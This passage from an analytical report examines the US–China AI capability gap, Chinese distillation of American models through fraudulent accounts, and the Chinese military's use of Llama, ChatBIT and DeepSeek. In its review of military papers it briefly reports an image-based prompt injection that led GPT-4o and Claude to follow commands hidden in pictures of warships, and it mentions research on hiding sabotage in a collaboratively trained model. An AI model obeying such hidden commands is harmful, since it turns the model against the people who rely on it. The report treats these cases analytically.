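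The nine points that came from the new tests are harder to interpret. They may reflect a weakness that the old tests missed. Artificial Analysis now gives 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45 percent in September, and developers cannot train their models on questions they haven't seen. 祁, an AI entrepreneur in China, thinks the change was reasonable and that the new tests probably did expose such a weakness.

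Privacy cannot be the whole explanation, because K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on two tests that Artificial Analysis does not class as private. It trailed the leaders by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks done on a computer. It did best on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of work on a computer, where it scored 67 percent and beat every American model. The content of the tests therefore seems to matter at least as much as their secrecy. K3.1 Pro is excellent at general computer tasks but much weaker at science and specialist knowledge, and the new index gives science more weight.

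Part of the nine points may also come from removing easy problems. For its physics test, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and K3.1 Pro 45, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve all 30 removed problems, they would have scored about 84 and 69 percent on the full set, a gap of 15 points. The removal would then have nearly doubled the gap without any change in either model. Item response models are much less vulnerable to this because they account for each task's difficulty.

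For the same reason, nobody can simply convert 18 points into months. Artificial Analysis has introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks models on one continuous scale and should make this easier. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American model on that index within 93 days. The article does not name the American model, which may not have been the best at the time, so three months is best treated as a lower limit on the general lag. At the end of 2026, the lag is probably longer, and could well be back around Epoch's average of seven months.

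### How far to trust the figures

Private tests are hard to game, but outsiders cannot check them. A Chinese developer could reasonably object to a low score on a test that an American government agency wrote and keeps secret. Artificial Analysis uses American models to judge the office work in one of its most heavily weighted tests, and they may favour work that resembles their own. It uses models from three companies to limit this bias, but all three are American. These complaints are fair, but they don't explain much of the gap. Terminal-Bench-Science, where K3.1 Pro has a 29-point deficit, is scored by automatic checks rather than by a model.

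Comparing public models also leaves out unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would lengthen the forward-looking gap from 8.6 months to about ten. American companies also do more safety testing before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to their real lead. Chinese companies have unreleased models as well, so these delays affect the gap only if one side holds its models back longer than the other. If the Americans wait six weeks and the Chinese two, the published figures understate the American lead by about a month.

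The measured gap also depends on when models are released. On the day of a Chinese release, the gap is about as small as it will get until the next one. K3 was 5.3 months behind when it appeared in July. By the day before K3.1 Pro came out in October, the gap had grown to about eight and a half months, although neither country had lost any ability. Headlines tend to appear on release days, so they tend to report the gap at its narrowest.

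For a country that wants to run a model on its own computers, the date the parameters are released may matter more than the date the model is announced. When Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had not yet released the parameters, and the best models that anyone could download scored 32, which was 14 points lower. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. China's armed forces might have had access earlier, but other countries had to wait until then.

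The most serious objection for military purposes is that the benchmarks measure civilian work. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one of its tests, models complete 657 tasks in finance, marketing and similar fields, using simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. The material is almost all English text, whereas a Chinese headquarters would presumably work in Chinese. None of the nine tests measures whether a model can pick out a camouflaged vehicle or keep working while an enemy feeds it false data. The coding tests are probably the most relevant, because armed forces need software for almost everything. Coding is also where Chinese models have come closest to American ones.

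A model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much per task. K3.1 Pro scores 46. An army with the better model but too few chips to run it at maximum effort could therefore get worse results than a rival with the weaker model and plenty of chips.

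## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite limits on their access to chips. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), one American official said that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by guarding access to their models if distillation is the main reason, but otherwise tighter access would mostly inconvenience paying customers.

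### How distillation works

A developer first chooses prompts, usually for a skill that its own model lacks. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It then filters the answers, for example by running any code they contain and discarding those that fail. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

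The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, needs more than answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Hinton and his colleagues trained the student to match all of these probabilities. If q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and p(w) is the student's, training reduces this error, summed over all possible tokens:

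error with probabilities = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

Companies that sell access to closed models don't give customers the full set of probabilities. A distiller sees only w\*, the token the teacher actually wrote, and can only train the student to find that token more likely:

error with text alone = −log p(w\*)

Suppose a teacher model gives Canberra a 90 percent chance of following "The capital of Australia is", Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 3 percent. With the original method, which trains on these probabilities, the student learns all three figures from one example. With text alone, it usually gets only "Canberra" and learns nothing about the alternatives. If the developer collected the answer many times, the average error from training on text would equal the error from training on the probabilities, so text can teach the same lesson but needs many more queries. In Interconnects' *How much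 does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, prefers to call the text-only method training on synthetic data. He considers it perhaps the most useful technique AI researchers have for everyday improvements.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap the text-only method could be. The Stanford team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher and Meta's LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, as the student. The team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and had the teacher produce more in the same style until there were 52,000, which cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five team members then compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's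 89 times.

The near-tie overstates Alpaca's quality. The test consisted of single requests, such as writing an email, and Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher did. It also named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. The $600 excludes what Meta spent on training LLaMA, and the 52,000 examples would have been of little use without that model.

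Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese researchers have openly published work on distilling American models. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a company pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly. There is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, but how much they do it and how much they gain from it are disputed.

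### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and commercial resellers to get around this restriction (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a second accusation in June, it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

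The table gives Anthropic's minimum count for each company. The last column uses Interconnects' rough assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 to 4 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer | 34 to 85 |
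| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 to 325 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | 288 to 720 |

DeepSeek is the best known of the four companies, but its campaign was small. Alibaba's averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, enough to pass DeepSeek's total in under six hours. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. He took the Moonshot and MiniMax figures more seriously, because Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of example answers and could reasonably have used ten times as many. Alibaba may have collected more than it could use as example answers, but developers also use strong models to clean up or grade other data, which takes many tokens and yields few.

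These counts come only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, an American think tank that favours protecting the US lead in AI, cautions that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic did describe how it identified the companies. For example, it matched records attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and used such records to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. This makes the attribution fairly credible, although outsiders cannot check the records.

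Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start collecting answers from a public model almost immediately, so waiting for access accounts for very little of a lag of five or seven months. The rest must come from choosing and filtering data, training, and the many parts of model development that another model's answers cannot replace.

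On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had accused, and Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok to the list of models the companies allegedly distilled. The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

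### Problems with the advisory

Some of the agencies' dates cannot be right. They say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list of teacher models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a month later. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025, so neither model could have helped train the original R1. Perhaps the agencies used "V3" for the whole family, which DeepSeek was still extending with V3.2 in December 2025, and got the end date wrong. The list of teacher models could then be accurate, but the dating error is careless in a document that accuses companies by name.

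The agencies may have listed every American model they found Moonshot using without judging which ones mattered. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, which was long obsolete, and GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had already made this accusation in July. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and shut off access worldwide for a time after the Commerce Department restricted the model on 12 June. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable's launch. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable probably had no impact as a teacher model for K3.

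That may go slightly too far. MiniMax's quick switch shows how fast a company can collect data, and Moonshot could have used some Fable data in a late round of training. But five weeks is almost certainly too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so Fable could at most have helped refine a nearly finished model. Moonshot had much more time to use older Claude models, and its 3.4 million exchanges with Claude predate Fable.

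There is also little evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect the companies' effort but don't measure how much their models improved. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

The timing of China's progress only partly supports the official view. SCSP estimates from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, which the agencies say it trained on distilled data. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models, so distillation may well explain part of the narrowing. But the agencies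 date the campaigns only from "at least late 2024", so distillation could explain earlier progress only if other campaigns went unnoticed.

The gap then roughly tripled during 2025, although the agencies say more Chinese companies took up distillation that year. Distillation may still have helped, since the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP also acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores can't be used to distinguish them from the effects of distillation.

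The agencies have a stronger case that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But they do not estimate that cost, so readers cannot tell how misleading the $5.6 million figure is.

### Beijing's replies

The Chinese government has denied the accusations while defending the practice. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published after Kratsios accused Moonshot, argues that the United States has no evidence and has ignored the very short time between American and Chinese releases. It adds that some Chinese models already lead the world and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

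After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against the companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not dispute any of the detailed claims about particular companies, though such claims invite a specific rebuttal.

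The argument about short intervals is somewhat convincing for Fable and K3 but hardly convincing for older teacher models. The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, did the initial training of its Inkling model independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start training it on example answers. But Moonshot had published K2.5 as an open model that others could legally learn from, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. This legal difference doesn't affect how fast a lead erodes, because a student model learns just as much from a teacher model it is allowed to use.

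### What a student can learn

Developers train a language model first on an enormous amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lambert thinks distillation helps mainly with the example answers, especially when a developer enters a field where it has little experience. He mentions advanced physics, where American models are far ahead.

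In reinforcement learning, a student model learns from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing power. A teacher model can grade these attempts, as Claude apparently did for DeepSeek, but it cannot make them for the student. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. Developers of open models have also struggled to make use of the strongest teachers, and smaller teachers have often worked better.

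Other commentators also doubt that Chinese progress depends on distilling American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers distilled data an excellent starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies. However, the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported came from Alibaba, which is odd if large companies need distillation so little. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. Training the same model with and without distilled data would test them, but only the developers could do this at full scale.

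A model trained by distillation can overtake the model it learned from, though American officials sometimes argue that copying keeps China permanently behind. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports a blind test in which developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Fable 5, for building the parts of websites that users see. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was also once ahead of its larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation within the company.

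Filtering is one way for a student to overtake its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves each of a set of hard programming problems 40 percent of the time. If the developer collects five answers per problem and tests them all, the chance that at least one is correct is:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The developer discards the failures and can then train the student on correct solutions to about 92 percent of the problems. This figure assumes that the five attempts are independent and that the tests catch every error, and the student will not necessarily solve that many problems itself. But the training data is better than the teacher's typical work. A developer can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or use reinforcement learning to improve on what the student learned from them.

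Filtering like this works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming. Legal advice and military plans are harder to filter, so a student model is more likely to pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Even K3's success was uneven. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

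### What a student cannot learn

A model trained on another model's outputs cannot copy reasoning that those outputs leave out. OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning by default, and Google, probably fearing distillation, hid Gemini's after first displaying it. Lambert considers answers much harder to train on without the reasoning behind them, though he thinks developers who distill models have found ways to obtain it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Reasoning that a model writes afterwards may be a tidy justification that omits the false starts and corrections that led to the answer.

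Companies can also withhold particular skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's poor hacking results, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and Claude's answers would contain few examples. The explanation is plausible, but K3 may have had less training in hacking. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was about level with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. The filters are also separate from the answers a student model learns from, so they don't pass to the student, and whoever runs it can leave them out.

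A company that distills a model still needs computers to run the result, just as it would if it had stolen the model. At one byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2,800 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 chips of the kind Stanford used for Alpaca. Alpaca itself would fit on one such chip.

A developer can partly avoid limits on chips by distilling only selected skills into a small model. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. A small model might also be enough for an armed force with a narrow task, such as summarising intercepted messages. These limits would then hold back broad, demanding uses much more than narrow ones.

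### Attempts to stop distillation

Anthropic responded to the campaigns it disclosed in February with software to detect suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on some new accounts, and information-sharing with other companies. Alibaba's campaign began two months later and was larger than the three earlier ones combined. Fraudulent accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each in Alibaba's campaign, up from roughly 670 in the earlier ones. The new defences had therefore not made large-scale distillation impractical. They may still have made it more expensive, and Anthropic may have found a larger campaign partly because it had improved its detection.

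In their September advisory, the agencies recommend similar detection and sharing, and also ask companies to subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic had already said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for training without harming ordinary customers. This could work better than closing accounts, because a distiller might not notice the damage until it had trained on bad data. But distillers already filter the data they collect, and the agencies report that distillers also check for such defences. A customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would get bad answers without warning, which seems a serious risk if the customer is a hospital or the Pentagon. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies give any evidence that worsened answers have weakened a Chinese model.

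The White House has mostly offered to help companies coordinate. In an April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with them about foreign distillation campaigns and, according to ASIS International, to explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The administration cannot easily oppose all distillation, because American companies rely on it to make smaller models. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios says that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

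Diplomacy has achieved little so far. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Freifeld reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Companies could protect their best models more effectively by offering them only inside their own products, but they would give up the large business of selling direct access. Lambert expects no leading laboratory to stop selling it soon, and thinks that blocking distillation completely is nearly impossible while they do. He expects chip restrictions to have much more effect, partly because getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

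## The Chinese military's use of Llama and other American models

Chinese companies needed thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, but Chinese military researchers could download Llama, the family of open-weight models that Meta has published since 2023. The best-known result is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Good evidence shows that military researchers had easy access to American models, but there is very little evidence that Chinese forces fight better as a result. Commentators have nevertheless often cited ChatBIT as proof that the open release of American models is strengthening the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

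### What ChatBIT is

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented ChatBIT in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024. Two of its six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, one at Minzu University, and three at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), which presumably gave the chatbot its name. The only funding they list is a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation. ChatBIT looks more like a university project with military partners than a weapons programme.

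The team wanted help with open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news reports and technical journals. They thought existing language models invented facts too often to be trusted with this work, so they collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and trained a version of Llama on them to answer military questions. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the team also hoped to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions later.

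Sources differ on which Llama model the team used. Pomfret and Pang, who broke the story for Reuters, named Llama 2 13B and said Meta had released it in February 2023. But Meta did not release Llama 2 until July 2023, so the name and the date cannot both be right. RSIS (2025), a think tank in Singapore, also named Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that they built on LLaMA-13B, a first-generation model. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2, but traces the model to a Meta paper of 27 February 2023, which introduced the first Llama.

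ChatBIT's base model was therefore about 16 months old when the paper appeared. If the team had used Llama 2, the base model would have been 11 months old. Meta had released Llama 3 by then, so the team's model was two generations behind.

The claim that ChatBIT reached about 90 percent of GPT-4's ability is also wrong. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on the first Llama, and Cheung explains that the figure refers to Vicuna. It is too high even for Vicuna, whose developers claimed 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, and used GPT-4 only to grade the answers.

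ChatBIT beat Vicuna by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on four standard measures, known as BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. All four measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The simplest version of ROUGE-1 is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the answer:

ROUGE-1 = matching words / words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "The laboratory is in Adelphi, Maryland". The wrong answer "The laboratory is in Adelphi, Virginia" matches five of the six words and scores 83 percent, while the correct answer "Adelphi, Maryland" matches two and scores 33 percent. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to reproduce their phrasing, so it could gain a few points without its answers becoming much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and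 Vicuna got wrong. Correct answers are more relevant to intelligence work than matching words, but a few examples chosen by the developers can't show how often ChatBIT is right.

### Why Meta's licence could not prevent it

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller set of examples, as the Stanford team did when it turned Llama into Alpaca. The added training slightly adjusts the model's parameters with each example, so the model keeps most of its general ability but becomes better at the new task. Llama was useful because its parameters were available, and fine-tuning requires access to them.

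Developers often save computing power with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in describing it. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

new matrix = W + B × A

A typical matrix in Llama-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has 5,120 rows and eight columns, and A has eight rows and 5,120 columns, the developer trains only 81,920 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many.

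Even without this saving, ChatBIT was probably very cheap to train. Alpaca's training cost less than $100. ChatBIT had almost twice as many parameters and training examples, so training it the same way might have cost around $360, assuming the examples were of similar length. Collecting the dialogues surely took more effort than the training.

Meta's terms prohibit the use of its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". When Pomfret and Pang asked about ChatBIT, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, called any use by the PLA "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But a downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, even offline, so Meta cannot see what the user does with it or switch it off. Meta could in theory sue, but it would have to enforce the judgment against a Chinese military institute. Cheung calls such restrictions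 "paper tigers". Anthropic can at least close an account once it spots a problem.

Closer vetting of users would not have helped much either. Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the files online within about a week.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is slightly unfair, since ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already been trained on about a trillion tokens, and Alpaca had needed only about half as many fine-tuning examples. Her skepticism is more convincing about knowledge, because a fine-tuning set of this size can teach a model to answer in the style of a military analyst but can cover only a small part of what an analyst needs to know.

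### American outputs in military research

In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown Foundation fellow who had also written about ChatBIT, analysed over 60 of the papers. According to the Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), distillation is widespread among researchers linked to the PLA.

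Reuters describes PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) suggests that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96. The unit wanted software that could describe a piece of code in a sentence, but it could not send secret code to an outside company. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using example summaries from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train an open model with 350 million parameters, which could run locally. The paper reports that this model was comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task.

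Reuters says the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. That seems unlikely, because sending such code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose of the project. The abstract by You and colleagues doesn't mention military code, and it follows the abstract of an earlier American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), almost sentence by sentence. Su and McMillan, at the University of Notre Dame, had done the same thing with a model of the same size, also because many organisations cannot share their code with outsiders.

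In June 2023, Su and McMillan had GPT-3.5 write one-sentence summaries of 2.15 million pieces of public Java code, then trained their small model on them in 10.5 hours. Programmers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 52 percent of the time and the small model's 46 percent. The researchers also published GPT-3.5's summaries, so the Chinese unit could have trained its model on them without contacting OpenAI, though it is unclear whether it did. Either way, a military unit reproduced one useful capability of an American model on its own computers, but it appears to have done so by following a published method about two years later.

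Cheung names an American teacher model in only three other projects that trained on a model's outputs:

- Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the paramilitary People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand.
- Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that classifies social media posts.
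- Researchers at Guizhou Minzu University, a civilian institution, used GPT-3.5 and kept only answers that agreed with one another.

Some of the projects with the clearest military purpose may not have used American models. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing contact with its operator. In 2026 researchers at the Academy of Military Science did something similar for target recognition in simulated naval operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters names no American teacher model in either case. A team can distil its own large model into a small one, which saves computing power without drawing on a rival's model. Cheung also finds that most distillation for policing and surveillance used Chinese teacher models.

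Other papers in Cheung's review are about attacking models. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. This technique could be used against a military that uses such models to read images, but it does not copy the models. The title of a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China, and Cheung's footnote to it, suggest that it is about hiding sabotage in a model that several parties train together, though Cheung presents it as an attempt to conceal a student model's origins. At least three other footnotes seem to have been swapped, which makes the review harder to check.

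The review is evidence that Chinese military researchers have trained models on the outputs of American models, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on those outputs. Counting every paper about distillation would greatly exaggerate how much they have taken from American companies.

### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

The Chinese military also has good domestic models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have used models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones, and that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so a military unit can run them on a closed network.

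The evidence comes mostly from tenders, in which a military unit describes a product or service it wants to buy. A Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, though Reuters could not verify all of them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. It also found that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools. The tenders became more frequent during the year, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

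The most detailed examples come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose analysts have read thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests such as these:

| Date | What the PLA body wanted | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A training ground for cyber operations, with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
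| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on radar and infrared signatures | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| Not given | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| Not given | Propaganda and "psychological attack" | DeepSeek |

A unit in Anhui province issued the March request no more than ten weeks after DeepSeek released R1. This timing suggests that at least one unit was watching commercial releases closely and did not wait for researchers to publish a military version. It does not prove that the PLA had become faster than it was with ChatBIT, because a tender is much quicker to write than a research paper.

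SCSP likewise finds documented use of DeepSeek and Qwen by the Chinese state, mostly in 2025 and 2026, but only indirect state ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. If American companies stopped publishing open-weight models now, the PLA would probably lose very little, though it might have lost more if they had stopped in early 2023, when the first Llama came out.

These systems still draw on American work. The only DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1. The laboratory that asked for 16 American chips was therefore probably planning to run an American model released under DeepSeek's name. McFaul and Bresnick add that Chinese companies trained many of the models the PLA wants on American-designed chips, and reportedly distilled some of them from American models.

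The PLA's gain from this second-hand distillation is as uncertain as the companies' own gain from distillation. Cheung points to a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Such answers are fairly weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also learn them from chatbot conversations posted online.

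### From a paper or tender to a fielded system

Two Chinese defence companies have tried Llama 2 on tasks closer to combat than anything ChatBIT does. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC had it choose settings for jamming an enemy radar, while a second program adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. The combination improved the jamming score by about 25 to 31 percent, according to Cheung (2024). Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

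AVIC measured this improvement in a simulation, using a scoring rule the researchers had to define themselves. A real radar crew might change frequency or tactics in ways the simulation left out, and a large language model may be too slow or too big for an aircraft's computer. The result is a good reason to continue the research, but it does not show that Chinese aircraft can now jam radars 25 percent better.

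There is also no evidence that the PLA uses ChatBIT. Its developers did not say whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The papers fall well short of supporting Cheung's 2024 conclusion that adapting Llama was improving China's national defence capabilities. In China, as elsewhere, researchers publish prototypes partly to advance their careers, and most prototypes never become products.

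A tender is stronger evidence of intent than a paper because a unit has specified what it wants to buy. But it may not lead to a contract, and the supplier may deliver late or provide something that doesn't work. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, sensibly treats such requests as a guide to the PLA's priorities and ambitions. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents leave little doubt that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI. That seems right about development, but they acknowledge that the documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption.

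Haver found one claim of delivery, from a Chinese defence contractor that said it had provided the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. Haver warns that contractors have reason to exaggerate, but the claim is plausible. Summarising public documents is one of the easiest military uses of a language model, and a unit could start without buying new weapons or changing how it fights.

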